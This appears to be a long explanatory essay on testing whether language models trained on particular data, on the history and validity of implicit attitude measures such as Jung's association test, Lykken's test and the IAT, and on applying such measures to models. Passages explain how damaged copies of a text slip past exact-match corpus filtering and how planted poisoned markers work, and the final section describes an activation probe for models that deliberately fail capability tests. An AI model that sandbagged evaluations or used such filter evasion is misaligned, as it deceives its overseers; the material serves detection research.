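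On excerpts from novels, this method found 62% of the passages labelled as memorised, and 82% of the passages it flagged had that label. Prefix completion found 64%, but only 57% of its flags were correct. Since about half of the excerpts came from unseen books, these figures imply false-positive rates of about 14% and 48%. The unseen books all dated from 2023, while the others were popular titles, so GPT-4 may sometimes have recognised a famous book from reviews or summaries instead of its text.

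*The New York Times* sued OpenAI with an exhibit of 100 examples of articles that GPT-4 allegedly reproduced almost word for word. In the same study, Ravichander and colleagues report that by May 2024 they could no longer obtain exact copies, probably because OpenAI had added further post-training or output filters. Tests with masked words still gave some evidence of memorisation. Liu (2025) notes in the slides for *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* that the newspaper apparently no longer uses the exhibit in the case.

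A model that fails to recite an item may still have trained on it. It may have learned from the item without memorising it, or later training may have suppressed the recitation. Correctly reciting a long and unusual item is strong evidence that the model trained on that text or a close copy, but it doesn't establish where the copy came from. For instance, developers are free to use GSM8K's training questions, so only its test questions would count as a leak.

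Free sampling can occasionally find such items without a prefix, as Barbero and colleagues showed with Open-Reasoner-Zero. The tester still needs the benchmark or a searchable copy of it to recognise them.

### Verbatim text that was never in the training data

Even if a model reproduces a text exactly, that doesn't prove the text was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first half of 50-token sequences and checked whether it reproduced the second half exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences.

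They then deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. These models still completed up to about 40% of the sequences. When they instead deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the models completed about 1%. Those were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

To explain this result, Liu and colleagues searched the remaining data for a small random selection of the sequences that survived exact deletion, and found a near-duplicate of every one. An exact search misses copies that differ only in spacing or by a single word. The researchers found no case in which a model seemed to have composed a long, unpredictable passage by itself.

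An attacker could exploit the same gap. The team took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including a news article and a blog post, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. Some copies had random tokens in place of real ones and others had random capital letters, so that none shared a long run of tokens with the original. After fine-tuning on these copies, models could complete the clean text. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could do so when random tokens had replaced half of the original tokens.

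Recitation is therefore good evidence that the content was in the training data in some form, but weak evidence that a particular string was. This matters for data poisoning because a developer who searches a corpus for the exact text of a known harmful passage could miss damaged copies, while the trained model could still write out the clean version.

### Markers planted in advance

The owner of a dataset can avoid many of these problems by planting a marker before anyone trains on it. *Winter Soldier* describes a way to do this without putting the marker itself in the data. The owner chooses a secret prompt $x^{(s)}$ and a secret response $y^{(s)}$, both made of random tokens, then builds poisoned texts $x^{(p)}$ that push a model towards learning the pair:

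$$\max_{x^{(p)}} \; \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(y^{(s)} \mid x^{(s)}\big),\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(x^{(p)}\big)\Big)$$

A high cosine means the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, so training on the poisoned text changes the model in nearly the same way as training on the secret pair would.

To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. Because the response is random, the owner knows the exact chance that a token would pass this check in an uncontaminated model. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, that chance is $20/49{,}136$, or about 0.04%. The chance that all five tokens of a five-token response pass is about $10^{-17}$.

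The researchers tested this by pretraining models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. They detected the secret with a p-value below $10^{-55}$, even though poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. Putting the secret pair directly into the data worked even better, but a developer could more easily find it and filter it out.

A test that uses a planted marker offers a level of certainty that an ordinary membership test can't, because nobody knows exactly how a clean model would score on a natural text. But it works only for someone who planted the marker in advance and knows the model's architecture and tokenizer.

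### Choosing a test and finding candidates

The right test depends mainly on what the tester already has.

| What the tester has | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One unusual passage and the model's probabilities | Loss compared with a reference model or clean control | Weak signal unless training repeated the passage |
| About 1,000 texts and a well-matched unseen set | Dataset inference | Mistakes differences in style for training |
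| About 100 texts and no unseen set | CoDeC, compared across models | Also responds to similar sources |
| Replies from a closed chat service | Completion or masked words | Misses text the model learned but doesn't recite |
| A dataset that nobody has trained on yet | Planted marker | Covers only that dataset |
| No candidate text | Free sampling | Misses most rare text |

Free sampling could supply candidates for the other tests, as it did when Carlini and colleagues ranked GPT-2's samples by membership scores. But testing a model on its own output introduces a bias. Sampling favours text that the model assigns high probability, so even an invented passage will tend to have a low loss. Comparing this loss with that of a clean control model helps, but the suspect model's loss may still be lower simply because it generated the text.

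A safer approach is to use the sample only to identify a possible source, then test the original text. The exam questions that Kwon and Zou found in Qwen's output would be a good case. A tester could search the web for the exams they resemble, collect several hundred original questions, and use dataset inference to compare them with unseen questions of the same kind. Repeating the test on a model known not to have trained on those exams would show how much of the difference between the two sets came from style.

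Poison may have no public original to find. The tester then has to fall back on trying suspicious strings as triggers.

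## Why do psychologists disagree about implicit measures?

Psychologists disagree about implicit measures because the scores change from one occasion to the next, predict behaviour only weakly, and may reflect the same attitudes that people report when asked. Researchers using an implicit measure infer an association from a person's performance or spontaneous response instead of asking about it. Word association, from which free-association probing takes its name, was one of the earliest implicit measures, and its first users encountered most of the problems psychologists still argue about.

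### Galton's 75 words

For *Psychometric Experiments* (1879), the English scientist Francis Galton tried word association on himself. He wrote 75 words on separate sheets, uncovered them one at a time, and timed how long about two ideas took to come to mind. He went through the list four times, about a month apart, in England and abroad.

The four rounds produced 505 ideas, but only 289 different ones. Of the total, 23% were ideas that came up in every round and 33% were ideas that came up only once. Galton had expected more variety. Among the associations he could date, a quarter of those from his youth recurred in all four rounds, but none of the 19 from recent events did. He wrote that such records "lay bare the foundations of a man's thoughts with curious distinctness", and chose not to print his own in full.

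Galton knew his own history, so he could explain an association that anyone else would have had to guess at. The word "abasement" made him think of a half-built house because he had read it as "a basement".

### Looking for a culprit

In 1904 two students in Prague, Max Wertheimer and Julius Klein, proposed using word association on criminal suspects. The examiner would mix cue words connected to the crime with neutral ones. A guilty suspect might give an incriminating answer, or hesitate while avoiding one. Carl Jung had already been using slow and odd responses to look for emotionally charged memories in psychiatric patients. He accused the students of plagiarism but later withdrew the accusation.

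*The Association Method* (Jung, 1910) describes a theft at Jung's own hospital, where someone had stolen a nurse's pocketbook containing 70 francs. Jung tested the three colleagues most likely to have taken it. His critical words included "fur", for an ornament in the cupboard where the nurse kept the money, and "Dosenbach", the name of a shoe shop on a receipt in the pocketbook. He suspected the head nurse, but her friend slowed down most on the critical words. The friend's delay was twice the next largest, and Jung concluded that she showed signs of guilt.

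The friend might have reacted for an innocent reason. The head nurse had learned the details while helping to look for the money, and might have passed them on. Jung also used general words such as "theft" and "police", which could disturb anyone under suspicion. He knew of this objection but kept using such words until someone could show that they gave misleading results.

Years before this case, in 1904, the psychologist William Stern objected that innocent people who fear a false conviction can show the same symptoms as guilty people. Interpsy's *A simple heuristic for distinguishing lie from truth* (2023) recounts a different objection, which Max Lederer raised in 1906. He dismissed an earlier success of Jung's, in which a young servant had not known that he was a suspect, and argued that people adapt to the test once they know how it works.

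Attempts to repeat the early experiments gave mixed results. Hofman (2025) writes in *Experimental Interrogations* that researchers in Prague, Breslau, Geneva and Zurich reported successes, while several Dutch experiments failed or were inconclusive. The psychiatrist Karl Heilbronner thought the main fault was the scoring. Without a fixed rule for which answers counted as significant, an examiner could connect almost any word to the crime. By the First World War, most psychologists and lawyers had abandoned the method.

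Jung continued to use the association test. In 1934 he tested Hans Näf, a Zurich dental technician accused of killing his wife with gas, on 407 words. Näf gave disturbed responses to two-thirds of the critical words and none of the neutral ones. Jung testified that Näf was guilty, and the jury convicted him. However, Näf had known exactly what he was accused of. Jung answered that, in his experience, innocent people react more to general accusations and guilty people to specific details. At a retrial in 1938, another expert argued that fear and the long investigation could explain the responses, and Näf was acquitted. Hofman found no other case in which a European criminal court heard an association test as evidence of guilt.

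### Lykken's decoys

The American psychologist David Lykken found a way to allow for innocent suspects who are frightened. His 1959 paper, which the American Polygraph Association (1978) reprinted, introduced what psychologists now call the Concealed Information Test. The examiner asks about a detail that only the culprit should know and offers the true answer among plausible decoys. For instance, if the murderer hid the weapon in a desk drawer, the examiner might ask whether it was the upper left, the lower right, the upper right, the middle or the lower left drawer.

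Electrodes on the hand record the galvanic skin response, a brief change in the skin's electrical resistance when something catches a person's attention. An innocent suspect may be terrified, but has no reason to react more to one drawer than to another. The decoys show how strongly this person reacts to this kind of question. Jung's neutral words could not provide this baseline, because "police" is more alarming than a neutral word whether or not the suspect is guilty.

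Lykken had 49 students commit a mock murder, a mock theft, both or neither. Another researcher, who did not know which, then asked six questions about each crime. A question scored two points if the true answer produced the largest response and one point if it produced the second largest. Lykken classified a student as guilty of a crime if they scored more than six of the twelve points for it. This was correct in 44 of the 50 interrogations where the student was guilty and all 48 where the student was innocent.

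The decoys also allow a tester to calculate the false-positive rate in advance. With ten questions and five equally plausible answers to each, an innocent person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most to the true answer each time. The chance of doing so on six or more questions is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.0064$$

or about one in 156. Six questions give less protection. Lykken estimated that his scoring would wrongly flag about one innocent person in 50, but if all five answers are equally likely to rank first or second, the figure is closer to one in 13. His perfect record with the innocent students probably owed something to luck.

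The test fails if innocent people have learned the details from newspapers or the police. It can also miss a culprit who never noticed the details. Many of Lykken's "murderers" had not noticed the chess set or the map in the room.

### How the Implicit Association Test works

Most of the modern dispute concerns the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a test of attitudes that Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. An examiner who uses Lykken's test knows which drawer held the weapon, but researchers who measure attitudes have no such fact to check their results against.

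The person taking the test sorts pictures and words with two keys. In *Examining the relationships among physician implicit bias, language, and Hispanic patient satisfaction*, for example, doctors sorted Hispanic and White faces along with pleasant and unpleasant words. For half of the trials, Hispanic faces shared a key with pleasant words, and White faces with unpleasant words. For the other half, the researchers switched the pairings. Someone with more negative associations with Hispanic people should find the switched pairings easier and respond faster.

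The usual score, $D$, is the difference between the average response times in the two arrangements, divided by the standard deviation of all the response times:

$$D = \frac{\bar{t}_1 - \bar{t}_2}{s}$$

If the averages are 850 and 700 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 300, the score is $150/300 = 0.5$. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents people who respond slowly to everything from getting large scores for that reason alone. A score of zero means neither pairing was easier.

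### How noise hides a correlation

Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, report that the correlation between people's IAT scores on two occasions, known as test-retest reliability, averages 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the people who score above the median the first time will score below it the second. Such scores are too unstable to diagnose one person, though they may be adequate for comparing large groups.

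Low reliability also makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of two measures, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

Suppose an attitude has a true correlation of 0.30 with some behaviour, and the reliability is 0.50 for the test of the attitude and 0.80 for the measure of the behaviour. The observed correlation will be about $0.30 \times \sqrt{0.50 \times 0.80} \approx 0.19$. Defenders of the IAT are therefore right to argue that a small observed correlation may reflect a larger true one.

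Researchers can also run the formula backwards to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate will be wrong if the inputs are. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and persistent critic of the IAT, gives an example in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021). A study of 12 people had found a correlation of 0.58 between race IAT scores and activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. If 20% of the variance in the scores reflects racial attitudes, as Schimmack estimates, the corrected correlation is $0.58/\sqrt{0.20} \approx 1.30$, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Either the 20% estimate is too low or the original correlation was a fluke, which is plausible with only 12 people.

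Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) looked for the source of the instability by modelling the separate processes behind people's responses on the race IAT. The processes that help people sort accurately were fairly stable over time, but the evaluative associations the test is meant to capture were not. The associations may change with the context, or the test may measure stable associations badly.

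### How well the scores predict behaviour

Three meta-analyses give the best-known estimates of how well the IAT predicts behaviour. Greenwald and colleagues (2009) covered topics from consumer choices to politics and race. Oswald and colleagues (2013) looked only at racial and ethnic bias, and Kurdi and colleagues (2019) covered behaviour towards social groups in general. The last column below translates each correlation into the share of people with above-median IAT scores who would also be above the median on the behaviour, assuming bell curves. A correlation of zero would give 50%.

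| Meta-analysis | Average correlation | High scorers who are also high on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues (2009) | 0.27 | 59% |
| Oswald and colleagues (2013) | 0.14 | 54% |
| Kurdi and colleagues (2019) | 0.10 | 53% |

The subject matter explains only part of the difference. Even for Black-White race relations, the 2009 review found an average correlation of 0.24, twice the figure for direct questions. Oswald and colleagues included newer studies and results that the 2009 review had left out, and found that the IAT did no better than direct questions. An earlier reanalysis, *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, had found that adding race IAT scores in two influential studies reduced prediction errors by only tiny amounts, and that the results did not hold up under other reasonable analyses.

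Kurdi and colleagues offer the defenders better evidence. After correction for measurement error, the IAT and direct questions each made a small separate contribution to predicting behaviour, with coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11. The average correlation rose to 0.37 in the few studies with the most suitable methods, including a close match between the test and the behaviour. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* illustrates the value of a close match, reporting that an IAT about Black hair predicted White Americans' support for a Black plaintiff in a related legal case, but a general race IAT did not.

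The choice of implicit measure also matters. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared four of them on 250 outcomes. No two measures led to the same conclusion in more than 75% of the analyses. A version of the IAT that uses only one target category predicted outcomes at nearly twice the rate of the next best test.

Defenders also point out that a small effect can do a lot of harm when many people make many decisions. That is a fair reason to care about the average, but it doesn't justify judging a particular employee or juror by their score.

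### Changing the scores

If the associations cause behaviour, changing them should change what people do. Forscher and colleagues (2019) pooled 492 studies, with more than 87,000 participants, that had tried to change scores on implicit measures. Many of the procedures changed scores, though mostly by less than 0.30 standard deviations. But the changes in scores did not account for any changes in behaviour.

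This is a problem for training programmes that use a lower IAT score as evidence of success. It is weaker evidence that the associations have no effect on behaviour, because most of the studies were short, relatively few measured behaviour, and noisy measures make it hard to detect a small effect of the associations on behaviour.

### One attitude or two?

Researchers often present the IAT as a way to measure attitudes that people can't or won't report. In *The Implicit Association Test* (2021), Schimmack argues that it mostly measures the same attitudes as direct questions do, with more error. If implicit attitudes were separate from reported ones, two implicit measures of the same attitude should agree with each other more than either agrees with a direct question, but they generally don't. Vianello and Bar-Anan collected the data behind the figures below. The second implicit measure, evaluative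 priming, records whether seeing one thing speeds up or slows down a judgement about another.

| Attitude | IAT with direct question | IAT with evaluative priming |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Politics | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Self-esteem | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham replied in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure* (2021) that many theories are consistent with these findings. In their view, a measure is implicit because of the conditions under which people respond, such as a lack of intention or control, and the underlying attitude may be the same one that people report. They add that correlations between measures are only one kind of evidence for validity. The reply is reasonable, but it means dropping the more striking claim that the test uncovers a separate, hidden attitude.

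In *Can The Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* (2021), Vianello and Bar-Anan fitted a different statistical model from Schimmack's to the same data. In their model, implicit racial attitudes made a small independent contribution to predicting contact between races, with a coefficient of −0.12. Schimmack could not distinguish that contribution from zero in his model.

Psychologists' conclusions depend heavily on how their models treat the agreement between two IATs. That agreement could come from a shared implicit attitude or from the method, since some people are better at switching between sorting rules. Researchers can't easily separate the two with the data, so they have to make an assumption.

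The same problem affects the largest recent attempt to settle the dispute. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, Axt, Connor and colleagues brought together supporters and long-standing critics of the IAT and tested 2,114 White Americans with four implicit measures, direct questions and laboratory tests of discrimination. Their model estimates that implicit and explicit attitudes correlate at 0.41 and that implicit attitudes have an effect of about 0.16 on behaviour.

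Schimmack disputes this model in *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a post on his blog, Replication Index. Two of the four implicit measures contributed little to the implicit factor, so two nearly identical IATs largely defined it. The model also assumed that none of the variance these IATs shared came from their method. Under one alternative assumption, the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes rises to 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.92). The interval excludes 1, so the two may still differ somewhat even under this assumption.

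Feraco, in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of ratial attitudes*, reanalysed the data and makes a more general point about adding a second test. Suppose people have only one attitude, which correlates 0.50 with a perfectly measured behaviour. A direct question measures the attitude with a reliability of 0.80 and an IAT measures it with a reliability of 0.50. Their observed correlations with the behaviour are about 0.45 and 0.35, and they correlate 0.63 with each other. In a regression that includes both, the coefficient for the IAT is

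$$\frac{0.354 - 0.447 \times 0.632}{1 - 0.632^2} \approx 0.12$$

This small coefficient would be statistically significant in a large sample, even though the IAT measures nothing that the direct question doesn't. The IAT helps only because a second noisy measurement cancels some of the error in the first. Such a coefficient can't establish a separate implicit attitude unless the analysis properly accounts for measurement error.

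### People or situations?

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) proposed that implicit bias belongs more to situations than to people. Individual scores change from week to week, but regional averages are stable and correlate with racial disparities in those regions. Payne and colleagues suggest that scores reflect whatever associations a person's surroundings bring to mind at the time, in which case test-retest correlations should be low. Jost similarly argues in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT* (2019) that critics are wrong to compare the IAT to measures of aptitude or height, because attitudes depend on context.

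Connor and Evers (2020) replied that averaging would produce the same pattern even if bias were a stable personal trait that the test measures badly. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 1,600 people has a standard error of 0.01. Small differences between regions are then detectable, although noise would hide differences of that size between individuals.

Schimmack cites a study that tested more than 3,000 medical students three times over six years. Race IAT scores correlated at 0.37 to 0.40 between any two occasions, and the correlation was no lower over the full six years than over the shorter intervals. If scores mainly followed changing circumstances, the correlation should have fallen over time. The scores also correlated with direct ratings from other years almost as well as with ratings from the same day, so the part that changed between occasions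 looks more like error than a shift in attitude. This is good evidence for a stable component, but it doesn't fully exclude the situational view, because people's surroundings can be stable too.

Average scores remain useful whichever side is right. *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias* used several hundred thousand scores from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take the test, and found that the average level of bias dropped right after the protests began. It then rose gradually, which the researchers had not predicted. Part of such a change may occur because a major protest attracts different volunteers to the site.

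A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias*, treats implicit bias as a pattern of responding shaped by a person's history, rather than as a hidden attitude. On this view, the pattern may or may not influence discrimination.

### Five questions for any indirect test

Testers should first check whether an indirect test gives similar results when they repeat it later with different wording and a different examiner. Similar results alone prove little, because a test can consistently measure the wrong thing.

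One way to validate a measure is to check whether it separates groups known to differ. Lykken could do this directly because he had decided who would commit which crime. Attitude researchers have to use groups that probably differ. Schimmack estimates that 64% of the variance in IATs about politics is valid, compared with about 20% for race, but most of the valid variance in the political IATs comes from differences between the two political sides. A test can separate the two sides well and still be poor at ranking people within each side.

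To find out whether an implicit measure predicts behaviour, researchers have to measure the behaviour separately, and reliably enough for a real relationship to show. They should also choose the behaviour in advance, since anyone who tries enough outcomes will find one that correlates by chance.

Psychologists disagree about whether implicit measures add anything to direct questions, which are easier to use and sometimes work better. In *Clinician Bias and Patient Experience in Cancer Genetic Counseling* (2026), Black patients reported a worse relationship with counsellors who openly endorsed stereotypes about patients. The counsellors' implicit prejudice no longer predicted patients' experience after adjustment for other factors.

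Finally, people may be able to fake their results. Someone taking an IAT can lower the score by deliberately slowing down in the easier arrangement. *Space-valence mapping of social concepts* also notes that people can predict their own results, so they may know what they have to hide. Lykken believed that nobody could suppress the skin response to a detail they recognised, although a guilty person might produce false responses to the decoys. In a pilot study from the same 1978 journal issue, 17 people trained in self-hypnosis or biofeedback became significantly better at hiding a chosen card from a polygraph operator, while 13 untrained people did not. The researchers had not assigned people to the groups at random, and hiding a card involves none of the pressure of a criminal case. Still, Lykken's students had no such training and little reason to try to beat his test, so his results can't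 show how well it would work on someone who had prepared for it.

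## Do implicit measures of language models predict what the models do?

Implicit measures can predict what a language model does when the behaviour closely resembles the test and occurs in the same conversation. Evidence that they work outside those conditions is weak, and one of the most impressive positive results might hold for almost any model that has learned English. Reading a model's internal states works better, but only if the tester already has a list of possible answers.

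### Testing a model instead of a person

The IAT measures how quickly people respond. Response time can't serve the same purpose for a language model, which does about the same amount of computation for each token, however easy the choice, so researchers record which word the model chooses. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) calls such a test an IAT but warns that it measures explicit semantic associations, not unconscious attitudes.

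In other respects, a model is easier to test than a person. A tester can repeat a question thousands of times and start each run with an empty context, so no answer influences the next. A tester with access to the weights can also read the model's activations as it processes the question.

The main drawback is that tiny changes in wording can have very large effects. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a test of whether GPT-4 could work out what a character in a story wrongly believes. The model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story placed an object on a box instead of in it. Other models agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert".

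Repeating a prompt doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a tester tries $k$ wordings of a question and runs each one $n$ times. Let $\sigma_w$ be the standard deviation of the true rates between wordings, and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation of single answers around the rate for their wording. The standard error of the overall average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{kn}}$$

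and increasing $n$ shrinks only the second term. Imagine that a model answers "Boeing" 30% of the time on average, and that the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After 10,000 runs of one wording, the sampling error is under half a point, but the standard error is still about 10 points. With 100 runs of each of 100 wordings, the standard error is about 1.1 points for the same number of answers.

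Lin adds that setting the temperature to zero doesn't reduce the error due to wording. It makes the answers to one prompt nearly identical, which can look like high reliability.

Comparing the suspect model with a clean control on the same prompts removes the part of this error that affects both models equally, but not effects specific to the suspect. For example, a planted preference for wolves mostly disappeared when Nief and colleagues left out the system prompt.

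### Biased associations in models that pass bias tests

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known association test for chat models. GPT-4 had shown almost no bias on standard benchmarks. For instance, when a question about two people didn't contain enough information to answer, it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

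The test gives the model two words that stand for social groups, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of other words. The model has to write one of the two group words after each word on the list. If $N(s, X)$ is the number of words from set $X$ that the model pairs with group word $s$, the score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a, X_a)}{N(s_a, X_a) + N(s_a, X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b, X_b)}{N(s_b, X_a) + N(s_b, X_b)} - 1$$

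where $X_a$ and $X_b$ contain the words stereotypically linked to each group. In one reply, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it gave to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, mathematics or engineering. The score is $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 \approx 0.43$, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype.

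Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19. The strongest racial results involved the words "black" and "dark", and the bias was smaller for African and Arab names. "Black" and "dark" have negative senses in English unrelated to people, so part of the score may reflect those senses rather than racial bias.

To see whether the associations affected decisions, the team had the models write short profiles of two people and then assign them to roles. GPT-4 tended to have Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. In a further analysis of GPT-4 alone, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the model discriminated half the time at a score of zero, it would do so about 73% of the time at a score of one.

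This link is weaker evidence than it looks. To match each score with a decision, the researchers put both tasks in a single prompt, so GPT-4 made its decisions with its own word associations in the context. They also designed the decision tasks to fit the associations. GPT-4 showed less bias when asked about one person at a time than when asked to choose between two.

Later work has reproduced the associations. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which applies the test to medicine, reports a mean score of 0.38 over 12,000 tests. The standard deviation was 0.71, so a single run is very weak evidence. Larger models again scored higher, with DeepSeek-Chat at 0.47 and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B at 0.22. This makes the score harder to use as a warning sign, because a model must learn a stereotype before it can reproduce one. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a score of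 zero might only mean a model can't detect stereotypes.

Another follow-up, *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), uses three translations of the prompts, each with and without the names of the language varieties under study. It includes both versions because earlier research had found more biased responses when prompts named the varieties. That finding fits poorly with the idea that the test works because it is too subtle to trigger a model's safety training, since naming a variety makes the subject more obvious.

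### Altruism and sad stories

Two studies seem to disagree about whether associations predict behaviour. Andric asked 24 models to label 32 words as "self-interest" or "other-interest". The models then answered 17 two-option questions, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all, and rated their own altruism on a questionnaire.

In *Beyond BFI*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025) had six models label 5,000 common English words as "comedy" or "tragedy", and did the same in Chinese. They then asked each model to write a story using five of the words it had labelled, and varied how many were "tragedy" words. Another model rated how tragic each story was.

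| | Andric | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The model | The share of "tragedy" words in the prompt, within each model |
| Behaviour | Altruistic choices in 17 scenarios | Tone of 600 stories per model |
| Correlation with associations | 0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.57) | Above 0.85 |

The two correlations measure different things. Andric tested whether models with higher association scores behave more altruistically than other models, while Ma and colleagues tested whether a given model writes sadder stories when its prompt contains words it labels as tragic. Their word list includes "bullying", which would make almost anyone's story sadder.

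A simple control would be to use one model's labels to predict another model's stories. If the correlation stayed above 0.85, the test would be measuring meanings that all the models had learned from ordinary text. It would then be useless for detecting poison, because other models lack the planted association. Lin cites the high correlation as a sign that implicit measures may suit language models better than questionnaires do, but without this control, the correlation doesn't show that the test distinguishes one model from another.

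Andric made the right comparison for that purpose but with too little data. A correlation of 0.22 would mean that about 57% of models with above-median association scores were also above the median on altruism, compared with 50% by chance. The confidence interval includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one, so the paper's conclusion that associations do not predict behaviour is too strong. Self-ratings did only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.36 that was also not statistically significant.

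The association test also had little chance of predicting behaviour. Its words included "selfless" and "greedy", which any competent model can sort correctly, and 42% of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1. The measure of behaviour was coarse too, because changing the answer to one scenario would move a model's altruism score by about six percentage points, while the standard deviation between models was only 8.8 points.

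Ma and colleagues also present their test as more reliable than a standard personality questionnaire. On repeated runs with the words in a different order, the models consistently labelled 74% to 86% of the English words, compared with 52% to 77% of questionnaire items answered consistently. But random answers would agree half of the time with two labels and a fifth of the time on a five-point scale, so the comparison favours their test. The results also depended on the number of words in each prompt. The share of words that Llama-3.1-70B consistently labelled "tragedy" fell from 36% to 25% when each prompt contained 100 words instead of 10.

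### When a model's answers about itself match its behaviour

Asking a model directly is not a safe alternative. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. When the researchers reworded the questions, most models' consistency fell within the range they had found in 150 people. Changing a colon to a question mark usually left at least three-quarters of the answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers. With the order reversed, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism questions, and Llama 3.1 8B to 28% of the racism questions.

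The questionnaires agreed with each other as theory predicts. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But neither score predicted behaviour. Sexism scores correlated negatively with gendered language in reference letters, and racism scores correlated negatively with differences between the neighbourhoods that models recommended to Black and white users. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women emphasised their warmth and generosity.

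A negative correlation is worse than no correlation for a safety test, because the models that behave worse tend to score better. Jung and colleagues suggest that openly sexist statements trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. They used only one everyday task for each questionnaire, so the correlations might differ on other tasks.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, looked for conditions under which self-reports do predict behaviour. They asked 11 models about broad personality traits and about specific intentions, such as how carefully the model would play a card game. For each model, they varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and correlated the answers with the model's behaviour across these settings. They also compared runs that kept the questions and the task in one conversation with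 runs that put them in separate conversations.

The last column below shows how well the behaviour in one kind of run matched the behaviour in the other.

| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
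| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. Even in the same conversation, their best correlation on the first three tasks was only 0.07.

For sycophancy, which here meant giving in to the opinion of a group, the correlation vanished once the questions were no longer in the context. Using a single conversation had been misleading because the questions influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The link that Bai and colleagues found between associations and decisions could have the same cause, and repeating their analysis in separate conversations would show how much of it remains.

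The correlation for honesty held up better on average, but when Kocielnik and colleagues pooled all four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations. The correlation for implicit bias was stable but reversed, with stronger stated intentions to avoid bias going with more stereotyped answers. A tester could use such a relationship only after learning its direction from other models. The study also measured this behaviour with an association test, so the result doesn't show whether associations predict decisions.

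### A Concealed Information Test for activations

Lykken's guilty knowledge test presented the true answer among plausible decoys. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's activations, in a method called Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR). PIR is meant to tell whether a model that gives a wrong answer has learned the right one, for example when it deliberately fails a test of dangerous capabilities.

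The tester first collects a set $K$ of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly under normal conditions. For each option $j$ of question $q$, the tester records the activation $x_{q,j}$ at the option's last token, then computes the average difference between the correct option $c$ and its decoys:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\Big(x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k_q - 1}\sum_{j \neq c} x_{q,j}\Big)$$

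Here $k_q$ is the number of options. For a new question, the tester scores each option by how far its activation points in the direction $w$, and takes the highest-scoring option as the answer the model has learned. On Gemma-2-9b, a direction found from ten questions worked about as well as one found from 160.

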